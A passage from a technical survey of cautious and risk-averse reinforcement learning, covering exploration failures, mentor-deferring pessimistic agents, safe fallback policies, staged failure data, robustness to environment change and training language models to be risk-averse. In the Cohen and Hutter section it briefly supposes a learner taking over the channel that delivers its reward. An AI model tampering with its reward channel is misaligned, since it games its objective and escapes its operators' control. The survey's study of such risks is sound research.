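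In their version of the maze, the ordinary CVaR method failed, a problem Greenberg and colleagues had explained four years earlier. Return capping earned high returns but did not settle on the long path in every run, even though it was given the correct cap. The combined method quickly settled on the long path. It also did best in a landing task where one side of the landing area gave unpredictable rewards, and it was the only method that learned to land on the safer side almost every time.

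These results warrant caution for two reasons. Luo and Delage used a simpler version of return capping than Mead and colleagues did, so the comparison may understate how well return capping can work. Luo and Delage also have no proof that the quantile part of their method converges from an arbitrary starting point.

### A policy that gathers around a false maximum

A learner whose objective includes no risk aversion can still make pessimistic estimates. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) describes a problem of this kind in two widely used methods, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3. Both aim for a high expected return, but they train two critics and use the lower of their estimates, because a learner that always picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick actions it has overestimated.

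Using the lower estimate makes training more stable but can limit exploration. The policy moves towards the action where the lower estimate is highest and then concentrates around it. If a better action has a low estimate only because the critics were trained on little data about it, the agent rarely tries it and the estimate stays too low. Ciosek and colleagues call this "pessimistic underexploration".

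Suppose an action is a single number, such as a steering angle, and the policy draws it from a normal distribution centred on 0. The useful actions are above 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the agent tries a useful action about 5% of the time. Once the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.1, the agent tries one about once in 3.5 million actions.

Estimates that are too high tend to correct themselves, so Ciosek and colleagues use an optimistic estimate to choose exploratory actions and keep the lower one for training the policy. ORAC adapts this idea to agents with cost limits.

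Unlike blindness to success, pessimistic underexploration leaves a model error as well as a poor policy. The critics are wrong about actions the agent hardly ever takes, and the agent's records contain little data that could correct these errors. As with the hot stove effect, the direct harm is that the agent gets less reward.

Newer methods give optimism a larger role. *Wasserstein Barycenter Soft Actor-Critic* (Shahrooei and Baheri, 2025) trains a pessimistic actor and an optimistic one, and explores with a blend of the two that becomes more optimistic during training. For actions like the steering angle, the blend averages the two policies' centres and standard deviations. If the pessimistic policy has a centre of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the optimistic one has 0.6 and 0.3, an equal blend has a centre of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so it tries an action above 0.5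 about 16% of the time.

On four simulated movement tasks, with five runs each, this method scored 5% to 20% higher than SAC. Ciosek and colleagues' method did better on one of the four. The scores varied a lot between runs, so the gains are uncertain, but they suggest that pessimistic underexploration moderately hurts performance on these tasks and seldom causes complete failure.

Two theoretical papers also favour optimistic critics. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2026) analyses a critic that takes the highest of several sampled estimates, whereas SAC takes the lower of two. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) instead adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions, and proves that its critic is then unlikely to undervalue an action by more than a limited amount. These results concern how efficiently an agent learns to earn reward, and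 do not account for damage it does while learning.

This pessimism complicates comparisons between cautious and risk-neutral learners. The risk-neutral agent in McCarthy and colleagues' study is a version of SAC, which Ciosek and colleagues found explores too little. So although the agent doesn't penalize randomness in outcomes, it may still avoid unfamiliar actions.

### Training language models to seek risk

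Risk-neutral training can also narrow exploration even when its estimates aren't pessimistic. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that learn mathematics by trial and error. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The model already strongly prefers certain approaches before this training starts, so if a better approach is rare, training may reinforce a familiar one instead.

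Their alternative is to maximise

(1/β) × log(average of e^(β × reward)).

When β is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. A positive β gives extra weight to the best answers, which makes the learner risk-seeking, and a negative β makes it risk-averse.

Suppose a model has three approaches, with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and uses them 1%, 80% and 19% of the time. The average reward is 0.49, so training favours the first two. But the second is so common that its share grows partly at the expense of the first. One risk-neutral update with a step size of 1 lowers the best approach's share from 1% to 0.95%. With β at 8, the same update raises it to 1.04%. With β at −8, it falls to 0.94%, so here a strongly risk-averse learner does only slightly worse than a risk-neutral one.

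Jiang and colleagues prove that a risk-neutral update can make the best option less likely in this way, and that a large enough β always makes it more likely. In a test with 100 options, they started each learner near an option with a reward of 0.6, while the best option had a reward of 1. The risk-neutral learner stayed at 0.6. Learners with β of at least 4 found the best option, although very large values of β slowed them down.

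They then trained five language models and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems, measuring how often a single answer was correct and how often at least one of *k* answers was. Ordinary training improved single answers, but several models became less likely to succeed than before training when given more than 256 attempts. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the average success rate rose from 9.9% to 11.8% with a single attempt but fell from 27.9% to 21.0% with 32 attempts.

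Risk-seeking training raised the success rate with 32 attempts by about 4 percentage points on average compared with ordinary training, and single-answer accuracy stayed about the same or improved. For one model, 8% of problems were never solved after ordinary training but sometimes solved after risk-seeking training, and 3% showed the reverse. Even after risk-seeking training, two of the models did worse with many attempts than they had before training.

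The solutions were lost mainly through a change in policy. The original models could produce them and training made them rarer, so lower success over many attempts does not imply that the model acquired a false belief about mathematics. Exploration is also almost harmless here, because a wrong answer wastes only computing time. A risk-seeking robot in the guarded maze would have more reason to use the short path, where most trips go well.

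These results show that risk-neutral training is a weak standard for good exploration. Even if a cautious learner knows at least as much as a risk-neutral one, both may have missed much of what a deliberate explorer would have found. If the cautious learner knows less, the comparison measures only the ignorance that caution adds to what ordinary reward-seeking leaves behind.

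## Cautious agents that can fall back on a mentor or a safe policy

The cautious agents that got stuck in GuardedMaze had nobody to show them the long path. A learner can avoid unfamiliar places and still learn about them if a mentor goes there first. It can also explore a little at a time if it has a safe policy to return to.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives the most general theory of such an agent. The agent is idealised, with unlimited computing power, and has a mentor, which may be a person or a policy that the designers already trust.

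### Planning for the worst of the likely models

The agent starts with a list of possible world models, gives each a prior probability, and updates these probabilities as it makes observations. The list may be infinite, and a model may let the next observation depend on the entire history. To choose an action, the agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy whose worst-case expected return across the selected models is highest.

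Suppose an agent assigns probabilities of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3% to four world models, and a shortcut is fatal only under the last one. With β at 0.95, the agent considers only the first three models, which total 97%, and ignores the danger. With β at 0.99, it also has to consider the fourth, so it avoids the shortcut. With β at 0.5, it uses only the most probable model and isn't pessimistic at all.

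An agent like this explores very little on its own, so at each step it may let the mentor choose the action. To decide whether to defer, it randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, then calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, which is always positive but can be very small. It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is zero. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, the mentor's value is 0.8, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The agent then has a 15% chance of deferring.

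### No unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter prove that a pessimistic enough agent will probably never make a given event happen for the first time. The event can be anything a program could recognise from the agent's history and next action, within set limits on time and memory. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof relies on a disaster model, which matches the true environment until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The agent's list includes this model because it has to include every model that a program can run within the set limits. Until the event happens, the disaster model and the true model make identical predictions, so no data can change their relative probabilities. As long as the disaster model has more than 1 − β of the agent's belief, the other models together have less than β, so the agent has to plan for the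 disaster model too. Any action that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another action, or defers if every action is worth zero.

The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/*w*,

where *w* is the disaster model's prior probability. This can require extreme pessimism. If the true model starts with a probability of one in a million and the disaster model with one in 100 million, β has to be within one ten-billionth of 1 for a 99% guarantee. The requirement is much milder if the mentor acts alone for a while first. If the mentor's data raise the true model to 50%, the disaster model rises in proportion to 0.5%, and a β of 0.99995 is enough.

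### Matching the mentor

The other main theorem, about performance, assumes that the agent's lists include the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that real rewards never fall below some small positive amount. Then, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy is eventually no more than any chosen margin below the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero.

The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter expect larger gains in practice, because they think people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real. This is an informal argument, and they ran no experiments.

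The theorem does not bound how long the agent will take to match its mentor. No such bound is possible in general, because an environment may contain traps that an agent cannot leave. The agent's calculations are also intractable for any large list of models, so engineers could build only approximations, which the proofs don't automatically cover.

### What the agent has not learned when it stops asking

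By the time the agent rarely defers to the mentor, it accurately predicts the results of its own policy. It also predicts the results of other policies it has followed often enough, including the mentor's, which it followed when it deferred. The theorems don't show that its predictions about other actions become accurate. If the mentor avoided a risky state, the agent has no data from that state, and if the mentor handled the state well, the agent has seen only the right response.

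The precedent theorem depends on this ignorance. The agent avoids an unprecedented event because it cannot rule out the disaster model unless the event happens. If the event is harmless, the agent keeps overestimating the danger until the mentor happens to disprove the model.

Designers sometimes want an agent to leave a possibility untested. An ordinary learner might try to take over the channel that delivers its reward to find out whether doing so increases its reward. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent would not run this experiment, because it keeps a model in which reward depends on whether its operators are satisfied.

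The option to stop or ask did not help the delivery robot because the robot was certain that braking on ice was safe. The pessimistic agent cannot be certain of this before anyone has braked on ice, since one of its models predicts that the first attempt will be a disaster. If its mentor has always steered on ice, the agent can safely do the same without ever learning what braking would do.

### Which changes the guarantee covers

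A model can depend on the whole history, so the true environment may include a road that closes on day 200. The precedent theorem holds for the agent's whole lifetime, including when the road closes. If every way of continuing is then unprecedented, and the agent is pessimistic enough to plan for the corresponding disaster, it hands control to the mentor.

However, the theorem allows the mentor to cause the event. Suppose a gust throws a helicopter into its first steep dive. Any action would now continue something unprecedented, so the agent defers. The theorem then holds whether or not the helicopter crashes, because the mentor is in control. A mentor who has never pulled out of a dive may do no better than the agent, and one who is no longer available can't help. So even if the agent's rate of deferral falls to zero, that doesn't justify removing the mentor.

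The theorem is harder to apply to familiar actions that become dangerous. A robot may have crossed a bridge a thousand times before a flood weakens it. If the robot can observe the flood, crossing afterwards is a new event, and the theorem can apply to it. But each event has its own bound, and a prior that favours simple models gives less weight to disasters that are more complicated to describe. If the bridge weakens at a random time with no visible sign, nothing in the robot's history distinguishes the fatal crossing from the earlier ones.

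The performance theorem has a different gap. It compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has fallen into a pit matches its mentor if the mentor could not climb out either. The precedent theorem makes the fall less likely, but the performance measure does not count the fall against the agent.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat each step's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step. They prove that in general an algorithm must either ask its mentor for help constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn, both the rate at which the algorithm asks for help and the gap between its performance and the mentor's can go to zero.

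In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this result to an agent that also has to earn reward. They compare the agent's reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same state and acts separately, so the comparison counts any reward the agent loses by falling into a pit. Their key assumption is that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states. Under this assumption, total regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than time, even when some mistakes are permanent.

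But learning can be extremely slow. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a state, the bound on total regret after *T* steps grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Halving the bound on average regret per step therefore takes 16 times as many steps when *n* is 1, and about four million times as many when *n* is 10. These are worst-case bounds, and real tasks may be much easier.

### Asking for help when something looks unfamiliar

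All these theorems assume that the agent can tell when it needs help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tests this assumption in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. The coin is always at the far right of the level in training but can be anywhere in testing. When it is moved, the agent tends to jump over it and keep running right.

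The agent was an ordinary learner, not a risk-averse one. The mentor was a second agent that had been trained with the coin in random places. It chose the action whenever the first agent asked for help. The experimenters ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared the methods at the same rate of asking for help.

They first tried five measures of how unsure the agent was about its next action. For example, the agent might ask for help whenever the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold taken from training. All five did better than never asking, by about the same amount. But the agent mostly asked once it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of the level, which was the real difference from training.

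The experimenters then used an anomaly detector, which learns what training observations look like and scores new ones by how much they differ. It did only slightly better than the five measures of doubt when it used the game's images, and clearly better when it used the agent's internal representation of them. But asking at random moments did about as well as the best version of the detector, and better than all five measures. This probably helped because many of the questions came early, before the agent had passed the coin.

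To find out how much better an agent could do, the experimenters trained two more systems on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than every other method. The system that saw the game's images asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The one that saw only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. This suggests that the agent's representation left out the coin. In training, running right was enough to earn the reward, so the agent didn't need to notice the coin.

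The agent therefore had a blind spot like those that Ramakrishnan and colleagues studied, and more caution would not have removed it. The experiment also did not account for the mentor's time, and the agent did not learn from the advice, so it would have needed the same help on the next level. *YRC-Bench* (2025) has a wider set of tests for rules on when to hand control to an expert, including grid worlds, video games and simulated robot tasks.

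### Exploring with a safe policy to return to

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) replaces the mentor with a safe but conservative policy, which engineers can train in a simulator or from recorded data. Its method, SOOPER, lets a learner try to improve on this policy while keeping the expected safety penalty in each episode within a set limit.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes that action and then follows the safe policy. If the total reaches the budget, the safe policy takes over. The estimate is pessimistic because it includes a penalty wherever the agent's world model is uncertain.

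Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has already incurred a cost of 4, and it predicts a further cost of 3. If the penalty for uncertainty is 2, the total is 9 and the agent goes ahead, but a penalty of 4 brings the total to 11, which is over budget, so the safe policy takes over. As the agent collects data nearby, the penalty falls, and the agent can go further before the safe policy takes over.

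SOOPER also plans in its world model, where it adds a bonus for uncertainty instead of a penalty. This leads the agent to seek out what it doesn't know, but unlike ORAC in the maze, it stays pessimistic about cost. Each planned route ends where the safe policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would get from there. This gives the agent a reason to find routes that don't trigger the check.

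Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the budget. They also prove that total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the agent approaches the best policy that respects the budget. The proofs require smooth dynamics, a world model whose uncertainty estimates cover its errors, and a starting policy that is safe under every model the agent initially considers plausible. The guarantee limits expected cost but does not rule out individual accidents.

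The experiments directly test one kind of shift, because the starting policies came from simulators with somewhat wrong physics. In five simulated tasks, SOOPER kept within the budget throughout learning and did at least as well as every other method that stayed within it. On a real remote-controlled car that had to get past three tyres, SOOPER earned roughly twice as much reward as the starting policy and stayed within the budget in five runs.

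Wendl and colleagues also varied the strength of pessimism and the bonus for uncertainty in a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright. With stronger pessimism, the agent stayed within its budget more reliably but performed slightly worse. With too small a bonus, it failed to enlarge the region it could safely use, and with too large a bonus, it spent too much time exploring. So in this task, whether the agent had a reason to explore mattered more for learning than how cautious it was.

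The choice of fallback affects how quickly an agent learns, too. Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with a method that braked when in doubt, on a task where a simulated robot had to reach a smaller target than before. Braking was safe, but the robot learned more slowly. A fallback that keeps working on the task also takes the robot to places that are useful for learning.

SOOPER can correct its overestimate of a danger if it can approach that danger without exceeding its budget. It is much less able to correct an error that all the networks in its world model share, because such an error doesn't show up as uncertainty. The proofs assume that the dynamics stay the same while the agent learns, so they don't cover a car whose tyres wear out during that time.

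### Learning about danger from recorded accidents

A mentor or safe policy that never gets into trouble produces no data about trouble. Engineers can supply that data by causing failures on purpose. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) steered simulated agents toward the nearest obstacle and added random noise to a robot arm's movements when the arm was close enough to topple a stack of blocks.

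Before the agent starts its task, these records are used to train a safety critic, which estimates the probability of a future violation, and a recovery policy, which tries to reduce that probability. When the critic estimates too high a risk for an action, the recovery policy acts instead. The task policy can therefore be trained for reward alone.

The method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in simulation, and three times as many on a surgical robot. In the block task, it did much worse without the recorded violations, but it worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of the 20,000 the researchers had supplied. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the agent could not escape it. Learning to detect danger from recorded violations seems easier than learning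 to escape it.

Newer methods therefore also record recoveries. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had people remotely steer a robot arm into likely failures, and also demonstrate how to escape from near-failures and how to do the task. Collecting this data took 30 to 60 minutes per task. On three real tasks, the method reduced failures that needed human help during later learning by an average of 73.1%, compared with the same learner without these protections. The method's critic uses a world model to look a few steps ahead. Replacing it with the critic from the 2020 method increased failures in a simulated football task by 92%.

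A critic trained on recorded failures can still miss unfamiliar ones. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) addresses this with a critic that also estimates how much evidence supports its risk prediction. The recovery policy takes over if either the predicted risk or the uncertainty is high. While a robot learned to plug in a USB connector, there were 15 unsafe events per three-hour session with this method, compared with 35 with a standard critic that used predicted risk alone. Uncertainty also fell as the critic trained on more records from one region of failures, as it should.

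The critic caught 82% of unsafe attempts in familiar conditions but only 57% after Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and moved the cables, which is a fairly modest shift. The 57% was still the highest rate among the critics they compared.

Some failures are too harmful to cause even once for training. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) deals with learning from records that contain few or no safety violations. Existing methods often treat every state in such records as safe, including states from which failure is already unavoidable. The paper's method turns a language model's descriptions of unsafe states into a cost function and uses a learned world model to generate artificial failures. This reduced violations in simulated robot tasks. Because the method uses prior knowledge of accidents in place of real ones, it depends on that knowledge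 and on the world model being accurate in situations the records barely cover.

### Who takes the risk

The approaches differ in who goes first into a dangerous place, and in what the learner gets out of it.

| Approach | Main cost | Who bears the risk | Errors it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter's agent | Intractable computation and a mentor on call | The mentor, who takes the unprecedented steps | Overestimated dangers that the mentor disproves |
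| Asking when unsure, as in CoinRun | The mentor's time | Whoever is affected when the agent fails to ask | Mistakes in situations it flags, for as long as help is available |
| SOOPER | A safe starting policy and resets between episodes | The robot and its surroundings, up to a budget | Overestimated dangers near what it already knows |
| Recorded failures | Staging accidents and recoveries | The equipment used in staging | Underestimated dangers of the kinds recorded |

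Recorded failures are the most direct way to correct the delivery robot's mistake about braking. Engineers could stage the crash at low speed against a soft barrier, reducing the harm from 10 to 0.5. The crash would then be worth accepting once Road A was about 0.5% likely to close, instead of 11%. The cautious robot could use the record without driving on Road B in training.

But the engineers would have to think of ice first. Cohen and Hutter's agent needs no list of hazards, because it treats everything unprecedented as a possible disaster. For the same reason, it learns about a hazard only if its mentor runs into it. A designer who expects some hazards and worries about others could stage the failures that are easy to stage and keep a mentor on call for the rest.

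## What happens when the environment changes after training

A mentor or a store of staged accidents gives a cautious learner data that it would not have collected itself. Experiments on changed environments also differ in who supplies the data. Some give the learner its data, or the set of models it has to guard against, so its caution cannot reduce what it knows. Others let the learner collect its own data, so whatever it avoided in training is still unknown to it when the environment changes. Cautious learners do well in the first kind of experiment. There is less evidence from the second kind, and most of it concerns exploration rather than caution.

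### Why aversion to model uncertainty is robust planning

Robust planning means choosing a policy that performs acceptably in the worst case among a set of possibilities. Queeney and Benosman (2023) prove in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a learner averse to uncertainty about its model is solving a robust planning problem. The proof covers a family of risk measures that includes CVaR.

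Suppose engineers think five models of a robot's surroundings are equally likely, and a policy has an expected cost of 20, 8, 6, 4 or 2 depending on which model is true. The average is 8, so a risk-neutral planner with a cost limit of 10 accepts the policy. A planner with the same limit that averages only the worst 40% of models, those with costs of 20 and 8, gets 14 and rejects it.

A second planner is risk-neutral but doesn't assume the weights are equal. It requires the policy to stay within the limit under any weights that give no model more than 50%. The worst such weights put 50% each on the models with costs of 20 and 8, which gives 14 again. The two planners get the same result whatever the five costs are, because the worst weights always put as much as the cap allows on the costliest models. Other risk measures in the family correspond to other sets of permitted weights.

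The worst model at one step of a plan may not be the worst at the next, so Queeney and Benosman apply the risk measure separately at every step. They assume that what is unknown about one action in one state is independent of what is unknown elsewhere, so the worst weights at each step can be combined into a worst case for the whole plan. Robust planning usually requires searching for the worst environment throughout training, but with a risk measure the learner only has to sort a few estimates and average them with unequal weights.

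The guarantee covers only models to which the planner already assigns nonzero probability. Reweighting multiplies a model's probability, so a probability of zero stays at zero. The delivery robot that was certain it could brake on ice had no model in which braking fails, so no degree of aversion to model uncertainty would have protected it.

### Changed bodies and poles

Queeney and Benosman also tested the idea on five simulated tasks. In one, a cart has to swing a pole upright, and in the others, robots with two or four legs have to walk or run. Queeney and Benosman trained each learner for a million steps in a single version of its task, then changed the length of the pole by up to 25%, the length of the two-legged robot's torso by up to two thirds, or the density of the four-legged robot's torso by up to half. They counted a policy as safe if it averaged no more than 100 unsafe steps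 per 1,000-step episode.

The learner generates its alternative models from its own data. It stretches or shrinks each recorded movement by up to 20%, so a cart movement of 10 centimetres could become anything from 8 to 12. It draws five variants, estimates the future cost after each, and gives the worst one 46% of the weight and the best one 6%. With the five costs in the earlier example, the weighted average would be 12.5. A risk-neutral version gives all five variants equal weight.

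| Method | Tests within the safety limit | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imagined variants, risk-neutral | 74% | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Imagined variants, risk-averse | 80% | 0.51 | 1.08 |
| Varied simulators, same feature as in the tests | 76% | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| Varied simulators, a different feature | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Training against an adversary | 82% | 0.48 | 1.05 |

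Costs and rewards are relative to standard safe learning. Considering variants at all accounts for most of the improvement, raising the share of safe tests by 23 percentage points. Risk aversion adds another 6 points. With five training runs per task, that smaller gain could partly be luck, although the average cost also fell.

The adversary is a second learner that took control 5% of the time during training and chose actions meant to raise the cost. It made the final policies about as safe as risk aversion did, but by deliberately causing danger. Outside a simulator, the risk-averse method would therefore cause less total harm. How much less is unknown, because the comparison covers only the finished policies and leaves out harm done during training.

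Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to a direct comparison. The cautious and risk-neutral learners had the same training budget, each collected its own data, and the cautious one did better after the change. But the imagined variants differ by up to 20% everywhere, regardless of how often the learner has visited a place. The learner's uncertainty doesn't grow where it lacks data, so it has no special reason to avoid unfamiliar states. Queeney and Benosman leave that kind of uncertainty to later work. The changes they tested, such as a longer pole, also only made a familiar task harder, whereas closing Road A sends a robot somewhere it has never been.

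### Learning from a fixed set of records

Caution cannot reduce the data available to a learner that works from a fixed set of records. In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023) use risk aversion as the only safeguard for such a learner. Their method, 1R2R, first fits several neural-network models to the records, then trains a policy on short simulated runs. At each simulated step, it draws several possible next states from the models and makes the bad ones more likely.

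A next state can look bad because the environment is noisy or because the models disagree. 1R2R penalises both in the same way. If the noise and the disagreement both follow normal distributions, and value changes one for one with the next state, CVaR at 10% lowers the value of an action by about

1.75 × √(disagreement² + noise²),

where both quantities are standard deviations. With a disagreement of 4 and noise of 3, the penalty is 8.8. With the same noise in a well-recorded place where the models agree, it is 5.3.

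Rigter and colleagues show the effect in a single-step problem. Ordinary training picks an action outside the range of the recorded data, where the models predict a high reward without good grounds. The cautious version stays within the data. It also chooses a steadier action over the recorded action with the highest average reward, because the results of that action vary a lot.

In a larger test, the learner had to convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline, at an exchange rate that moved at random. In the worst 10% of runs, 1R2R with CVaR scored 64.0, while the same method without risk aversion scored 31.4. Over all runs, its average was lower, at 78.8 against 99.7. A version with only one model, which could not detect disagreement between models, still scored 61.3 in the worst runs, so nearly all the benefit here came from aversion to randomness. In a simulated HIV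 treatment, risk aversion raised both the worst-case score and the average, though the runs without it varied widely. On several robot tasks, training failed completely without risk aversion.

These experiments show how caution protects a learner from errors in its own models, but not what happens when the environment changes after training. Rigter and colleagues use "distributional shift" to mean that a policy strays from the records it was trained on, and they test each policy in the environment that produced those records. They also chose the method's settings by trying policies out in that environment. An engineer who relied on records because live trials were too dangerous could not do this.

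The advantage can become a disadvantage when a learner has to collect data again, as happened when pessimistic policies trained on recorded data were moved to a new live task.

### A bridge that moves by one cell

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known small test of a changed environment, the lava world. An agent on a grid crosses a bridge over a lake of lava to reach a goal on the far side. The bridge stays in the same place throughout training, but in the test it is one cell higher or lower. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

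Leike and colleagues trained two standard learners, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. Their average test scores were −72.5 and −78.5. Even an agent that reached the goal on its last step would score about −50, so these averages imply many complete failures. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

Neither learner was risk-averse, so the result is a warning about risk-neutral learning. The agents also had the information they needed, because they observed the whole grid, including the moved bridge. The bridge had always been in the same place during training, so they could succeed without using its observed position. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had much the same problem. More exploration might not have helped, since an agent that visited every cell of the training map would still have seen only one map.

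Caution might have helped here. Leike and colleagues suggest a risk-sensitive policy that keeps as far from the lava as possible, though they did not test one. Suppose the bridge is three cells wide and equally likely to shift one cell to either side. An agent that always walks down the middle stays on the bridge, while an agent that walks along one edge has a 50% chance of stepping into the lava. The margin protects the agent when a danger it already knows about moves slightly, but it would not help if the bridge disappeared and the only other route crossed ground the agent had never visited.

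### Exploration and new starting points

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, changed only where the agent starts, which makes exploration matter. The agent moves on a five-by-five grid. In training, it always starts in one corner, four steps along the edge from the goal. In the test, it starts in another corner and needs eight steps to reach the goal.

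They compared two learners that keep a separate value estimate for every action in every cell. One explores by epsilon-greedy, and the other adds a bonus to each action,

*c* × √(ln *t* / *N*),

where *t* is the number of steps so far, *N* is the number of times it has tried that action in that cell, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. After 1,000 steps, the bonus is 1.31*c* for an action it has tried 4 times and 0.13*c* for one it has tried 400 times.

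Both learners quickly mastered the route they trained on. From the new corner, the learner with the bonus reliably took the best route, while the epsilon-greedy learner did much worse and its performance varied a lot over 100 runs. Results were similar in a second set of simulations, which changed the effects of actions instead of the starting point. Jiang and colleagues chose each learner's settings by its score in the changed environment, so both sets of results show how the methods perform when well tuned for the change.

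A known bound on the number of steps this type of learner needs for accurate estimates everywhere helps explain the difference. The bound is inversely proportional to how often the learner tries its least-tried action, so it doubles if the learner tries that action half as often and is infinite if the learner never tries it. This holds whether the learner avoids a cell out of caution or because it has found a better route. The learner often visits the cells along its usual route, so its performance in training gives no sign of the problem.

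The main experiment used Procgen, a set of video games whose levels are generated by a program, so experimenters can test a learner on levels it has never played. Jiang and colleagues gave their learner a bonus for trying actions whose returns were uncertain because of its own ignorance, but not because of chance. Several networks each estimated a range of possible returns for an action, and the bonus depended only on how much the networks disagreed. Suppose one network estimates a range of 2 to 10 and another estimates 4 to 12. They differ by only 2 at each end, so the learner's ignorance is small and most of the spread between 2 and 12 is due to chance.

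After 25 million training steps per game, this learner's median score on new levels was almost three times that of the standard method it built on. It did significantly worse when the bonus also rewarded randomness in outcomes. A learner could therefore explore what it doesn't know and still avoid gambles with known odds, as ORAC did in the guarded maze.

Jiang and colleagues think exploration helps partly because a learner on a new level often ends up in bad positions that it rarely reached in training. In a game where a fish has to eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones, for example, a learner that tried longer, less rewarding routes in training is more likely to act well when a new level starts it in a bad position. The helicopter lacked this kind of experience because it had never pulled out of a dive.

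These experiments vary exploration, not attitude to risk, so they are only indirect evidence about caution. They support the claim that a learner can perform worse later because of places it neglected in training. They don't measure how much more a cautious learner would have neglected, and the epsilon-greedy learner neglected enough to fail even though it was risk-neutral. Losing a life in a video game is also harmless, so the results leave out the harm that caution is meant to reduce.

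### Whether the caution survives

A cautious learner might still do well after its environment changes if it stays cautious, since it could then treat unfamiliar places with care. But learned caution, like learned knowledge, can fail to carry over to a new situation. If that happens, the learner no longer acts cautiously and still lacks the knowledge that its caution kept it from gaining.

The clearest evidence comes from Qwen3-8B, a language model that Zhang and colleagues trained on low-stakes gambles. In the workshop version of their study, the model chose the safe, cooperative option at astronomical stakes 2.45% of the time before training. Training on worked answers (supervised fine-tuning) raised this to about 65%. A variant called tie training, which adds questions where the best options are equal in value, raised it to 67%. Preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of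 better and worse answers, raised it to 46%. Zhang and colleagues' July 2026 paper reports 70%, 70% and 52% for these methods, respectively, and 39% for activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs.

The target attitude at these stakes is extreme, because under the utility function in these experiments, all prizes above about $1,000 are worth almost the same. A medium-stakes question that Dhoot and colleagues reproduce offers an 86% chance of $28,000 or a 78% chance of $890,000, with a loss of $70,000 otherwise in both cases. The second gamble is worth about $665,000 more on average, but the target agent takes the first because it has the smaller chance of a loss. A model that has learned this attitude from prizes of up to $100 has to keep ignoring prize size when prizes are vastly larger.

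A rate of 70% is a large increase from 2%, but it offers little protection when choices repeat. A model with an independent 70% chance of choosing safely each time would make ten safe choices in a row only about 3% of the time. The model's ability to recognise cautious reasoning doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since a version that Zhang and colleagues trained to score reasoning ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time.

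The same arithmetic applies to the delivery robot that had a small doubt about braking. As long as it planned for the worst, it steered on ice and never crashed. Suppose its caution lapses 30% of the times it meets ice, and it then brakes because it thinks braking is almost certainly safe. Its chance of a crash in 100 trips along Road B is about 53%, so its expected harm after the closure is 53, compared with zero if its caution never lapses and 92 if it always brakes. Caution that works 70% of the time removes less than half of the harm because the robot meets ice repeatedly.

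The form of a question can change as well as the size of its stakes. Dhoot and colleagues tested such changes, for example by replacing probabilities with words such as "likely" or by asking the model to act through a software tool instead of picking an answer. They compared models that had learned caution from a written self-description with models that had trained directly on the gambles. On two Qwen models, the best self-description version took the right action an average of 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the direct methods. On two Gemma models, the direct methods did as well or better.

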